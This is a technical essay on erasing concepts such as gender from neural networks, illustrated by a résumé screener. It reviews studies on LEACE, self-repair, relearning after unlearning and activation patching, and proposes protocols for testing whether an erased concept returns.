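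A direct test would compare the odds ratio between each attribute and diagnosis at the old and new hospitals, then erase the attribute, using a random edit as a control. If this account is right, erasure should help most where the odds ratios differ and hurt where they agree. None of these studies ran that test, although the public X-ray collections already record age and sex.

### Whether there is a separate "sex" to remove

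The problem with the male version of a woman's X-ray points to a more general objection. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) deny that sex is a trait separable from its supposed effects.

Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, which admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. A common analysis treats sex as a cause of both department choice and admission, then holds the department fixed to isolate the "direct effect" of sex. This assumes modularity, meaning that one can change one link in a causal diagram without changing the others.

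Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply with a comparison to religion. One Catholic can stop going to Mass and remain a Catholic. But if nobody went to Mass, believed in the resurrection or recognised a pope, Catholicism itself would be different, because these beliefs and practices are partly what it is, not just its effects. In the same way, they argue, the fact that mathematics attracts more men and strikes people as masculine is part of what it means, socially, to be a man or a woman.

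They support this with an example about earlobes. Rejecting applicants for having attached earlobes would be irrational and unkind, but it would not be discrimination in the usual sense, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. Sex stripped of everything that depends on it would be no more important than an earlobe, and it would not be what anti-discrimination law is about. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, similarly conclude that one often can't coherently imagine changing only a person's social category.

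If they are right, "remove gender and keep everything else" is not a well-defined instruction, because the planner's year of parental leave may be both part of her work history and part of what it means to be a woman in the labour market.

An eraser needs only a labelled contrast, not a theory of what sex is, but that leaves open which contrast to use, as a toy version of the king example shows. Suppose a model represents each word with two numbers, one for gender by definition and one for masculine or feminine associations, and its preference for "he" is their sum. We can apply mean-difference projection with either of two contrasts that someone could reasonably label "gender".

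| Word | Representation | Preference for "he" | After erasing mechanic vs. nurse | After erasing king vs. queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| queen | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| mechanic | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| nurse | (0, −1) | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Both erasures have exactly the expected mathematical effect. Erasure based on the king–queen contrast removes the legitimate use of gender along with the stereotype. Erasure based on the mechanic–nurse contrast preserves the legitimate use, but only because someone had already separated words gendered by definition from words gendered by stereotype. Even then, "king" loses half of its link to "he", because part of what makes it masculine in this model is an association it shares with "mechanic". Something similar may explain why 2DAMA lost a third of its factual effect. So the engineer's reply shows that erasure is possible,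 but not which version of gender was erased.

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) offers a way to make that choice explicit. It treats race as a high-level summary of lower-level features and requires the modeller to state which features belong to it, so that others can dispute the list. In the paper's example for gender, having attended Barnard, a women's college, rather than Columbia is plausibly part of the category. An employer running the paired test could count names, pronouns and women's colleges as part of gender, but not parental leave. A critic who thinks leave belongs on the list could then add pairs of résumés with and without it and rerun the test.

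## Testing whether the concept returns within the same model

An eraser acts at one place in a model, and later layers may reconstruct the concept from the information that remains. The logistics planner's résumé still mentions her year of leave and her hobbies, so an engineer who removes gender at layer 9 may find that a probe can detect it again at layer 11. People use "coming back" to describe several different events, which have different causes and need different remedies, though some don't need a remedy at all.

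### Leftovers, re-derivation and takeover

Sometimes nothing has come back, because the eraser removed only the form of the concept that a linear probe detects. Suppose a layer represents each applicant with a single number $x$. In group A it is −1 or +1, equally often, and in group B it is −3 or +3. Both groups average zero, so LEACE has nothing to remove and leaves every number as it is. A linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5, since an applicant at +3 outranks everyone in group A and an applicant at −3 outranks nobody. But many networks contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input and turn a negative one into zero. Two of them are enough to compute

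$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$

which is 1 for everybody in group A and 3 for everybody in group B. One layer up, a linear probe with a cut-off at 2 makes no mistakes. The later layer has only put leftover information into a simpler form.

Re-derivation takes more work. Here the erased layer no longer represents gender, but it still represents the leave and the hobbies, and later layers infer gender from them, as earlier layers did.

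The line between leftovers and re-derivation is blurry. In a typical language model, each layer takes input only from the layer below, so if the engineer edits every token, everything above the eraser depends on the edited numbers. Any information about gender that a probe finds at layer 11 must have been present in some form at layer 9, where a large enough nonlinear probe could itself infer gender from the hobbies. The distinction still matters for the remedy, because a nonlinear eraser might remove a leftover like $|x|$ while removing little else, but to prevent re-derivation it would have to remove the information about the leave and the hobbies too.

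Takeover, which researchers call self-repair, happens when an engineer ablates a component instead of a direction. Suppose one attention head (a part of a layer that moves information between tokens) lowers women's scores by 3 points. A later head has no effect on the scores until the first head's output is removed, and then it lowers them by 2 points. Ablating the first head therefore narrows the gap only from 3 points to 2.

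### A background that survived its erasure

Fel and colleagues found a clear example of an erased concept leaving traces in DINOv2, a vision model. The task was to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and the concept to erase was the background. In all 2,066 training pictures, landbirds appeared against land and waterbirds against water, so a model could classify them all correctly from the background alone. The test pictures showed each of 256 birds against both backgrounds.

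After LEACE at layer 9, the linear probe fitted before the erasure scored an AUROC of 0.44 at detecting the background, and a newly fitted one scored 0.59. A nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Within two layers, both the original and refitted linear probes worked again.

LEACE had given the two backgrounds the same average representation, but the representations still varied in a different direction for each background. Suppose pictures with water sit at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and pictures with land at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), but the product of the two numbers is 1 for water and −1 for land. The nonlinear units in the next layers can approximate this product, and a linear probe can then read it.

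Fel and colleagues trained the whole model with the eraser in place, so its layers had time to adapt, and a frozen model might behave differently. To separate the effect of erasure from that of adaptation, they also built a much smaller network with six useful inputs and one unwanted one. After they erased the unwanted input from the trained network, but before any further training, a small neural network used as a probe could still read it with an $R^2$ of 0.90 to 0.93. ($R^2$ is the share of the variation that a probe explains, so 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.) In an untrained network with random weights, the figure was 0.94 to 0.95. A layer of ReLUs that mixes the concept with other inputs apparently creates products of them without being trained to, and a linear eraser doesn't remove these products. An engineer should therefore expect linear erasure in the middle of a network to leave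 some of the concept behind.

These figures measure what a probe can read, not what the model uses. Fel and colleagues prove that a purely linear readout can't use a leftover of this kind to reduce its errors; a nonlinear layer has to decode it first. A résumé screener that computes a weighted sum directly from the erased layer is therefore much less likely to use the erased concept than one with ten more layers on top.

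There is only indirect evidence on whether DINOv2 used the background information that became readable again. Fel and colleagues compared LEACE with their own method, which penalises a model during training for relying on a concept. At layer 9, their method was more accurate than LEACE on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. LEACE may have done worse because the surviving background information kept misleading the model, or because the erasure damaged the model's recognition of birds.

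### A galaxy's size, readable one step later

Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, ran a similar test on a frozen model, AION-1, so training could not complicate the results. AION-1 takes measurements of a galaxy's brightness, with or without an image, and helps predict its redshift, the stretching of its light that astronomers use to judge distance. The concept to erase was the galaxy's spatial extent, or how spread out its light is.

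AION-1 clearly uses the image to estimate redshift. When Zhang and colleagues replaced each galaxy's image with a compact blob of the same brightness, the $R^2$ for redshift fell from 0.931 to 0.556, with the largest drop for the most extended galaxies.

They fitted LEACE on about 54,000 galaxies and applied it to the output of the first of the model's twelve blocks. Each block uses attention to mix information across tokens, then processes each token separately. The table shows the $R^2$ of newly trained linear probes on other galaxies. The control is a LEACE eraser fitted to shuffled labels, which removes one direction unrelated to extent.

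| Stage | Extent, unedited | Extent, erased | Redshift, unedited | Redshift, erased | Redshift, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of block 1 | 0.903 | 0.000 | 0.820 | 0.715 | 0.819 |
| After block 2's attention step | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.823 | 0.817 | 0.823 |
| End of the encoder | 0.936 | 0.913 | 0.918 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

A single attention step made extent almost fully readable again. The most likely explanation is that the eraser's guarantee covered only the average over a galaxy's tokens, not the individual tokens. Suppose an extended galaxy has two tokens with the values 1 and −1, and a compact one has −1 and 1. The average is zero for both, so an eraser fitted on averages has nothing to remove. An attention step that gives the first token a weight of ¾ and the second ¼ then produces ½ for the extended galaxy and −½ for the compact one. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that AION-1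 recomputed what they had erased, because their probes can't distinguish that from the model forming a different representation.

The redshift columns show that redshift was nearly as readable right after block 2's attention step as in the unedited model. The later blocks normally add a good deal of information about redshift, but they added less after the erasure, so by the end the loss in readability had grown to 0.054, compared with 0.011 for the control. Apparently, the later blocks couldn't use the recovered version of extent as well as the original, so it wasn't a full substitute.

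That is good evidence that a concept can be readable again without being equally useful to the model. However, the redshift figures come from new linear probes on the encoder's output, not from the predictor Zhang and colleagues had trained for the task. They therefore measure the information available to a predictor, not the change in its answers.

### Amnesic probing and self-repair

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to remove grammatical properties from BERT and then checked how well it could still predict words. They also erased properties from lower layers and trained new probes on the layers above, which could recover some of the properties. This was early evidence that a concept successfully erased at one layer may return before the output.

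Their experiments on BERT's final layer show why a test needs to include behaviour. A linear probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Removing this information slightly raised BERT's word-prediction accuracy, to 94%. The final layer encoded phrase boundaries, but BERT no longer relied on them to predict words, possibly because it had already used them in earlier layers.

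The same experiments show why this test also needs a control. Removing broad part-of-speech categories cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%, so BERT evidently needed part of speech. For grammatical dependencies (the role a word plays in its sentence), accuracy fell to 7% after erasure and to 12% after the random removal. INLP had removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and almost any edit of that size would have ruined the model, but without the control the drop would have made dependencies look like the most important property.

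Elazar and colleagues also ran a check that should be more common. After the erasure, they gave the model the true label again and retrained only the word-prediction step. Accuracy rose to 97% with part of speech restored, so the eraser hadn't destroyed much else that the model needed, but accuracy reached only 74% with dependencies restored.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath and colleagues, 2023) reported that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer often compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that this kind of compensation, called self-repair, also occurs after ablating single attention heads in models of various families and sizes. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied a lot from one text to the next, and was sometimes larger than the loss. An engineer who ablates a "gender head" therefore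 can't assume that the rest of the model will behave as before.

Ordinary redundancy can easily look like self-repair. In AION-1's first block, a probe on one head's output predicted spatial extent with an $R^2$ of 0.767, the highest for any single head. Zeroing that head changed the $R^2$ for redshift by less than 0.002 for both compact and extended galaxies. A probe on the other eleven heads together predicted spatial extent with an $R^2$ of 0.771. Those heads already carried the information, and they couldn't have changed in response to the loss because all heads in a block receive the same input at the same time.

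An engineer can detect a real takeover by ablating a head while holding later components at the values they had in an unedited run. If the ablation changes the output more when those components are frozen than when they are free to change, they had been compensating for the ablated head (self-repair). Zhang and colleagues used the same technique on a different head and four later ones to test whether the later heads passed on its effect, and found that they hardly did.

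### Cues that have already spread

A concept can also survive because the edit comes too late. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied image classifiers that rely on a visual cue, such as the background behind a bird or an object next to a car. They ran each classifier on a picture with the cue and on the same picture without it. In the run with the cue, they replaced the activations at the cue's location in a chosen layer with those from the cue-free run, then let the classifier finish.

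They measured how much of the cue's effect this swap undid. If $z$ is the score for the predicted class, $z_0$ the score when the picture never contained the cue, and $z_l$ the score after a swap at layer $l$, then

$$W_l = \frac{z - z_l}{z - z_0}.$$

Suppose the cue raises the score from 6 to 10. If a swap at layer 3 lowers it to 6.4, the swap has undone nearly all of the effect, and $W_3$ is 0.9. If a swap at layer 9 lowers it only to 9.6, $W_9$ is 0.1.

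In 86% to 93% of the pairs, depending on the dataset and the network, $W$ dropped to a low value and stayed there for several layers. The median onset was 57% to 66% of the way through the network. The difference between the two runs had usually begun to spread beyond the cue's location before then. Wang and Lu call the later stage "evidence lock-in". The cue was in the picture throughout, and by the middle of the network it had affected numbers at other locations, which the swap didn't change.

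Some loss of control is unavoidable in this design, because a standard vision transformer computes its answer from a separate summary token. Once that token has attended to the image tokens for the last time, changing them can't alter the answer. The informative result is therefore how early control is lost.

Unlike the experiments on DINOv2 and AION-1, this one measures the model's output, so it tests whether the model uses the concept, not just whether the concept can be read from it. The experiment replaces everything at one location instead of removing one concept everywhere, so it doesn't test LEACE or similar erasers, but its practical lesson still applies to them. If an engineer edits only the tokens of the planner's name, two thirds of the way through the model's layers, the résumé's other tokens may already reflect her gender.

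Wang and Lu also trained a small network to choose the layer for each picture and rebuild the numbers at the cue's location. On the bird pictures, this raised accuracy for the worst group from 75.8% to 93.8%, while using the best single layer for all pictures raised it to 91.4%. Someone has to mark where the cue is, which is feasible for a background but much harder for gender in a résumé.

### A test protocol

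An engineer can use the following steps to check whether gender returns in a résumé screener after being erased at layer 9. The steps require separate sets of résumés for fitting the eraser, training the probes and measuring the results.

1. At layer 9, try the linear probe from before the erasure, then train a new one. If the new one clearly beats chance, the eraser doesn't fit these résumés, perhaps because it had too few examples or a different kind of text. Fix that first.
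2. Train a nonlinear probe at layer 9, and let it see separate tokens, not only their average. If it succeeds, gender was never fully removed. If it fails, a larger probe might still succeed.
3. Train linear probes at every later layer, with and without the eraser, and note where gender becomes readable again.
4. Measure the screener's behaviour on pairs of résumés that differ only in gender. Then fit a second eraser at the layer where gender reappeared, with the first still in place, and measure again.
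5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with control edits. These can be random directions with the same average squared change as the real eraser, or an eraser fitted to shuffled labels.

The first three steps follow a series of probes that Fel and colleagues propose, each relaxing one restriction on the original probe. The last in their series is a separate model that reads the text itself, which is useful for monitoring but doesn't show what the screener's layers contain.

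The second eraser in step 4 tests whether the model uses the concept once it is readable again. Suppose, with invented figures, that the unedited screener gives women 6 points less than men with the same résumé, and that an eraser at layer 9 narrows the gap to 4 points, but gender is readable again at layer 11. If a second eraser there narrows the gap to 1 point while a control edit leaves it at 4, the screener was using the gender that had returned. If the second eraser also leaves the gap at 4, the linearly readable gender at layer 11 probably isn't the source of the remaining gap, and the engineer should look for nonlinear traces or check other layers.

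| Nonlinear probe at layer 9 | Linear probes higher up | Gap in scores | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fail | Gone | The erasure worked for this purpose |
| Succeeds | Fail | Gone | Leftovers that no later layer decodes |
| Succeeds | Succeed | Gone | Gender is readable again but not used |
| Succeeds | Succeed | Remains | Later layers probably use the leftovers |
| Fails | Succeed | Remains | Re-derivation, or too weak a probe at layer 9 |

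An employer who only needs even-handed scores could accept any of the first three rows. A hospital that shares embeddings with outsiders could accept only the first, because they can train any probes they like. The third row is also less safe than it looks if the model will be trained further, because that training could teach it to use information that is already readable.

### Erasing at every layer

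If a concept returns at a later layer, an engineer can erase it again. Belrose and colleagues introduced a procedure for this, called concept scrubbing, in *LEACE*. The engineer fits an eraser at the first layer and applies it, runs the edited representations through the next layer, fits a new eraser to the result, and continues through the last layer. The order matters because each erasure changes what later layers receive, so an eraser fitted to a later layer of the unedited model would remove the wrong direction.

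Repeating the edit at later layers also removes the concept again if it returns after the first projection. Each transformer block adds its output to a running total, and Fel and colleagues point out that the blocks after a projection can add the concept back along the direction that was removed. If the edit covers only some tokens, attention can also bring in the concept from the others. Karvonen and Marks edited every token at every layer, which may partly explain why their edit still worked when a college was the only hint of race.

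Erasing a concept can make a model much worse at predicting text. When Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part of speech from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. Much of that increase comes from losing the concept itself, since predicting the next word well requires knowing whether it should be a noun or a verb. Gender matters less for most text, and Karvonen and Marks's edit did little harm to general knowledge except in Gemma-3 12B.

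Scrubbing also interferes with legitimate uses more than erasure at a single layer does. After single-layer erasure, a model may re-derive gender in time to write "she" in the planner's reference letter, but scrubbing removes that chance. Scrubbing is also still a linear method, so every layer can contain leftovers like $|x|$, which the next layer can use before the next eraser is applied.

A screener that ends in a weighted sum may not need any of this. If the engineer erases gender from the last representation before the sum, no later layer can decode any gender information the eraser missed, and one eraser disturbs the model far less than thirty would. This equalises the average scores, but not necessarily the pass rates.

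A model that writes text is harder to protect this way because it converts its last layer into word probabilities with a nonlinear step, then takes the words it produces as new input. For such a model, a reasonable compromise is to start with one eraser, find the layers where step 4 shows the model using the returned concept, and add erasers only there. Each eraser is fitted to the model's current weights, so the engineer has to refit and retest all of them after any update.

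## Testing whether the concept returns through training or new input

An employer might fine-tune its screener every year on the latest hiring decisions. If gender helps predict those decisions, training will tend to bring gender back, even if the engineer removed it thoroughly.

### Why training restores a useful concept

Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, nudges every weight in whichever direction reduces the model's errors. Suppose a screener's score $s$ is a weighted sum of the activations $a_j$ in its last layer, and training minimises half the squared difference between $s$ and the rating $y$ that recruiters gave. One step then changes the weight on unit $j$ by

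$$\Delta w_j = \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-s)\,a_j\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The weight changes whenever the unit's activation goes along with the errors.

Suppose past recruiters rated women 3 points lower than equally good men, and the screener scores both alike once gender is erased. With equal numbers of women and men, its errors average −1.5 for women and +1.5 for men. Suppose also that one unit is 1 when a résumé mentions baking pastries and 0 otherwise, and that half the women and a tenth of the men mention it. The average in the formula is ½ × 0.5 × (−1.5) + ½ × 0.1 × 1.5 = −0.30, so the next training step lowers the scores of résumés that mention baking. The same thing happens to every other unit that correlates with gender, and together these units replace the erased concept.

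The formula also implies that gender should not return if the ratings contain no gender gap beyond what qualifications explain. In that case, the errors don't differ between men and women, so training doesn't strengthen a unit that responds only to gender. Removing that gap from the ratings may therefore protect an erasure better than using a stronger eraser. A general language model has no such protection, because training on ordinary text always rewards predicting "she" after "queen". Keeping the eraser in place during training isn't enough either, since it blocks one direction and training can move the concept to another.

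### Pruned neurons and their replacements

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) tracked how a removed concept returned during retraining. They used three small language models fine-tuned to find the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They ranked each model's neurons by how differently they responded to place names, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model on the same task.

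In DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, pruning reduced the F1 score from 0.937 to 0.034. Retraining raised it to 0.915 after two passes through the training data and to 0.928 after eight. The concept also moved between layers. Before pruning, layer 6 held the largest share of the neurons that responded most to place names, at 22%, while layer 4 held 14%. After retraining, layer 6 held only 9% and layer 4 held 20%. One neuron in layer 5 that had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" began to respond to "Damascus" and "Palestinian". Neurons that picked up the concept had often responded to related words before. This fits the formula, because a neuron whose activity already correlates with the missing concept gets a larger update. Lo and colleagues caution that this relationship is loose.

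The pruned model may have recovered quickly because the task is quick to learn. The original fine-tuning took only three passes, so two may be enough to learn it from scratch. In DistilGPT2, another of the models, pruning half the neurons at random cut F1 from 0.443 to 0.219, while pruning the supposed place-name neurons cut it only from 0.434 to 0.385. The ranking therefore did not pick out the neurons that mattered most to this model's performance. The experiment shows that pruning fails to keep a concept out when later training rewards it, but not that the pruned model had kept a memory of the concept.

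### Equal outcomes can require knowing the group

If fairness is defined as equal pass rates, training a model to be fair can restore the concept of gender, just as biased labels can.

Suppose men's scores are spread evenly from 20 to 100 and women's from 0 to 80. A single pass mark of 70 admits 37.5% of the men and 12.5% of the women. To admit the top quarter of each group, the employer needs a pass mark of 80 for men and 60 for women. A network with only one pass mark can get the same result by adding 20 points to women's scores, but it must then infer which applicants are women. It could instead drop the information that separates the two groups' scores, but that usually makes it less accurate. Lipton and colleagues proved that, for a given limit on the gap in pass rates, the most accurate classifier uses a separate threshold for each group.

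Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, found that image classifiers take this route without being explicitly trained to. They trained networks on CelebA photographs to predict one attribute, such as "attractive", with a penalty for giving positive answers to one group more often than another. They tried twelve penalty strengths for each of 72 pairs of attributes, then trained a linear probe to predict the group from each network's last layer. In 71 of the 72 pairs, the probe tended to become more accurate as the penalty grew, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. For "attractive" and gender, its accuracy rose by more than eight points, to 98%.

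To find out whether the networks relied on the group, Lohaus and colleagues built an imitation of each one:

$$F(x) = f(x) + a_1\,g(x) + a_2 .$$

Here $f$ scores the attribute without any fairness penalty, $g$ estimates the group, and a positive $F$ means a positive answer. In the hiring example, $g$ would be 1 for women and 0 for men, $a_1$ would be 20 and $a_2$ would be −80. For "attractive", the imitation agreed with the penalised network about as often as a second network trained from a different random start did. Replacing each person's $g$ with a typical value for the other gender changed up to 30% of the decisions, compared with about 7% when a network was retrained from a new random start. Where the penalty had barely reduced the gap, as for "smiling", the effect was too small to distinguish from the variation caused by retraining.

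Lohaus and colleagues argue that such networks probably amount to disparate treatment under American law, since a 1991 amendment to Title VII forbids different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests. The experiment demonstrates a pressure towards encoding the group, but it doesn't show an erased concept returning, because nothing had been erased from these networks. This matters to an employer who erases gender from a screener and then fine-tunes it for equal interview rates, because the fine-tuning creates pressure to encode gender again. Lohaus and colleagues don't expect the same behaviour from methods that train the representation itself to contain no group information.

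### When training wears a concept away

Training can also weaken a concept that interferes. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) studied this in a network small enough that they could follow every feature. Its encoder compresses 16 inputs into four numbers, and its decoder reconstructs the inputs from those four. Each input is zero 90% of the time. The researchers trained the network to stop reconstructing one input, B, while still reconstructing the other 15.

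With the encoder frozen, suppression reduced the output for B to chance at detecting B, with an AUROC of about 0.50. Restoring a single number saved from before the suppression raised the AUROC to 0.82, so the network still contained information about B. When the encoder could also change, B's contribution to the four numbers shrank by about 99%, and the same repair had no effect. The table shows how well three probes could then read B from the four numbers.

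| Probe for B | Before suppression | After suppression with a trainable encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.867 | 0.511 |
| Decision trees | 0.931 | 0.722 |
| Decision trees, slight noise added | 0.915 | 0.502 |

An engineer using only a linear probe would have concluded that B was gone. The decision trees, which can draw more complicated boundaries, still detected B, but they no longer could after the addition of random noise a tenth as large as the typical hidden value.

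Nearly empty inputs probably account for most of the remaining 0.72. The other 15 inputs are all zero about 21% of the time, and in those cases the four numbers are exactly zero without B and very slightly different from zero with it. A probe that recognised only those cases and guessed at the rest would score 0.685. Activations in a real language model are rarely this clean, so such a faint trace might not be much use there.

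Samanta and colleagues also identified why B's contribution had faded. They went back to the networks with frozen encoders, unfroze the encoders and trained them only on the 15 other outputs. B's contribution again almost vanished. In a control that used the same data with B set to zero throughout, its contribution didn't change, and the tree probe still scored 0.927. B was unrelated to the other inputs but shared the four numbers with them, so it only added errors to their reconstructions. Gradient descent reduced those errors by shrinking B's contribution. Gender is related to many other things in résumés, so an employer can't count on it fading like this.

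### Relearning erased knowledge

Tests on larger language models usually concern knowledge of a subject rather than a concept like gender. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) erased 18 subjects, such as Harry Potter and uranium, one at a time from two models. They asked multiple-choice questions with four options about the subject, trained the edited model on a few paragraphs about it, and asked again.

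Suslik and colleagues compared several ways of erasing a subject. RMU trains a model so that its representations of texts on the subject look random, and CRISP trains it to suppress internal features that respond to the subject. SNMF removes such features directly from the weights. None of the three changes the embeddings, the numbers a model assigns to each token before the first layer. Their own addition, EMBER, finds components that tokens such as "Hogwarts" share and subtracts them from the embeddings of at most 174 tokens per subject. The table shows average accuracy, where guessing gives 25%.

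| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, erased | Llama 3.1 8B, after relearning | Gemma 2 2B, erased | Gemma 2 2B, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 23% | 70% | 43% | 56% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22% | 47% | 30% | 47% |
| CRISP | 37% | 76% | 33% | 55% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 27% | 52% | 29% | 42% |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29% | 35% | 38% | about 44% |

The unedited models scored 84% (Llama) and 73% (Gemma). The clearest comparison is RMU on Llama, where the concept appeared equally erased with and without EMBER, but scores then recovered to 47% with EMBER and 70% without it. Testing only right after the erasure would have missed this difference.

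The size of the recovery can mislead when methods remove different amounts of knowledge before retraining. SNMF with EMBER regained only 6 points on Gemma, the least of any method, but it still ended slightly above CRISP with EMBER because it had removed less of the knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also objects to comparing methods by the size of the recovery. It compares versions of a model that had forgotten the same amount before retraining, and judges them by their accuracy on held-out questions afterwards.

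### A model that never had the concept

A rise from 23% to 70% could still combine recovered knowledge with new learning, because paragraphs about Harry Potter can teach something even to a model that was never trained on him. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) partly addresses this by retraining on some of the erased facts and testing on others. It concludes that common methods produce shallow forgetting. But a model can use some facts to guess related ones, so testing on separate facts doesn't rule out new learning.

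The best control is a model that went through the same training without the concept. An engineer gives both models the same new data and compares how much of the concept each can use after $t$ steps:

$$\text{advantage}(t) = R_{\text{erased}}(t) - R_{\text{never}}(t).$$

If the erased model reaches an AUROC of 0.80 after 100 training steps and the control model reaches 0.65, the difference of 0.15 is evidence that something survived the erasure. After 10,000 steps both might score 0.95, so the comparison has to start early. The test data matter less with this control because both models benefit equally from them.

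*UNO* (Mandal and Gottwald, 2025) compared small image generators that had unlearned a concept with controls trained without it. A generator that had unlearned male faces relearned them faster than its control learned them, so the faces had left a trace. A generator that had unlearned the digit 1 relearned it more slowly than its control, which Mandal and Gottwald take as a sign of real forgetting. It may be, but a model that had returned to the never-learned state would learn the digit at the same speed as the control. The unlearning may have moved the weights to a place from which the digit is harder to learn.

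Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught small language models invented facts, applied various unlearning methods, and compared the results with control models that had received the same training without those facts. Some unlearned models matched the control on the phrasings used in training but not on new ones. On the new phrasings, their loss on the supposedly forgotten facts was on average 2.82 nats below the control's, which corresponds to giving the right answer roughly 17 times as much probability. Repeating the control's training shifted its results by up to 0.93 nats for 90% of the facts, so one control model isn't enough. A fixed pass mark is also unreliable, because in a test that retaught the facts and measured the damage to everything else, the control itself met the limit in only 7 of 45 cases.

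Gender is harder to test because nobody can train a useful language model on text that never mentions it. An engineer could borrow the idea of invented facts by making up a group, adding signs of membership to some résumés, and teaching one copy of the model about the group but not another. After erasing the group from the first copy, the engineer would retrain both. This doesn't directly test the erasure of gender, but a method that fails on an invented group is unlikely to do better on gender, which appears throughout the training text.

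*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that even harmless fine-tuning tends to revive erased content. Ideally, a model retrained without that content would not regain it this way. *BLUR* (2025) found that the effect grew with the overlap between the new data and the erased material. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) found the same kind of return in image generators. One that had lost the concept of a car drew cars again after fine-tuning, even when asked for an airplane. An employer should therefore test with the kind of data it will use for updates, and also with unrelated text, to see how much of the return comes from training itself.

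### Return through a description

A concept can also come back without training. In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) tested five erasure methods on text-to-image models, with 206 concepts ranging from dogs to company logos. They asked for each concept by name and then by descriptions that avoided the name, such as a loyal companion with a wagging tail. A classifier checked whether the concept appeared in the picture.

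MACE was the best method for blocking everyday objects requested by name. The object was absent from 98.6% of those pictures, but from only 70.5% when the request was a long description. The unedited model is an essential control because even it doesn't always produce the object from a description.

| Share of pictures that show the object | Unedited model | After MACE |
|---|---|---|
| Request by name | 94.3% | 1.4% |
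| Long description | 76.8% | 29.5% |

MACE removed nearly all of the response to names and about three fifths of the response to descriptions. Its effect on long descriptions of celebrities is hard to judge, because the unedited model already failed to produce the right person 92.5% of the time. After erasure, the person was absent from 97.6% of the pictures.

The model's weights did not change between the two kinds of request, so this is not relearning. Wei and colleagues suspect that many methods cut only the link between a concept and its name, which a better method could fix. But a model may also assemble a dog from fur, four legs and a wagging tail, and there are good reasons to keep all of these in the model. A generator trained without any pictures of dogs might do some of this too. Testing one would separate the two explanations, whereas testing the unedited model would not.

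An edit to what a model has stored will always be limited because the model can still infer the concept from clues in the input. Each new résumé contains evidence of gender, and the prompt can state it outright. An eraser that runs on every input can still remove what the model infers, as long as the inference ends up in a direction that the engineer erased. Karvonen and Marks's edit did this when a college was the only hint of race.

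To tell inference from relearning, an engineer can run the same résumés, with and without the clues, through the current screener and the version saved before the latest fine-tuning, using the same eraser settings. If the gender gap appears in both versions but only when the clues are present, it comes from the input. If it appears only in the current version, training brought it back. If that gap also disappears when the clues are removed, the fine-tuning has taught the screener to use them, and the engineer needs to fit a new eraser and look for a gender gap in the new training data.

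## Strengthening the model's awareness of the concept

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a language model to reject racist statements increased its bias on an indirect test, apparently because the model had become less likely to represent race. Sun and colleagues reduced the bias by making the model represent race more strongly. This case is evidence against the expectation of engineers who erase race from a model, that it will be less biased if it represents race less.

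One study compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B. The base version had only learned to predict text, while Meta had trained the aligned version further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Explicit prompts asked the model how much it agreed with statements such as black is more related to "grenade" and white to "walkman". Implicit prompts listed the two objects and asked the model to write "black" or "white" after each, using each word once. The 9,232 prompts covered stereotypes that link Black people with weapons, guilt and negative qualities.

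| Share of biased answers | Unbiased model | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit prompts | 0% | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit prompts | 50% | 64.1% | 91.4% |

The aligned model did much better when race was unmistakable. Its implicit score was 38.5% when names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced "black" and "white", so it linked the bad words to White names somewhat more often than to Black ones. The score was 93.6%, almost the same as with no hint, when the prompt said to treat black and white purely as colours. Sun and colleagues concluded that the aligned model interprets the two words as colours unless the context makes race clear.

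### What activation patching found

To check this inside the model, they adapted activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activations in one run with activations saved from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the technique with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
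2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the activations at one layer and position with the saved ones.
3. Measure how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris.
4. Repeat for other layers and positions.

If patching one place changes the answer to Paris, the model was using information about the landmark in that place. Patching changes only what differs between the two prompts, so it is more specific than ablation, which also removes whatever else the activations carry, such as the language of the prompt. Wang and Lu also used a form of activation patching when they swapped activations between pictures with and without a visual cue.

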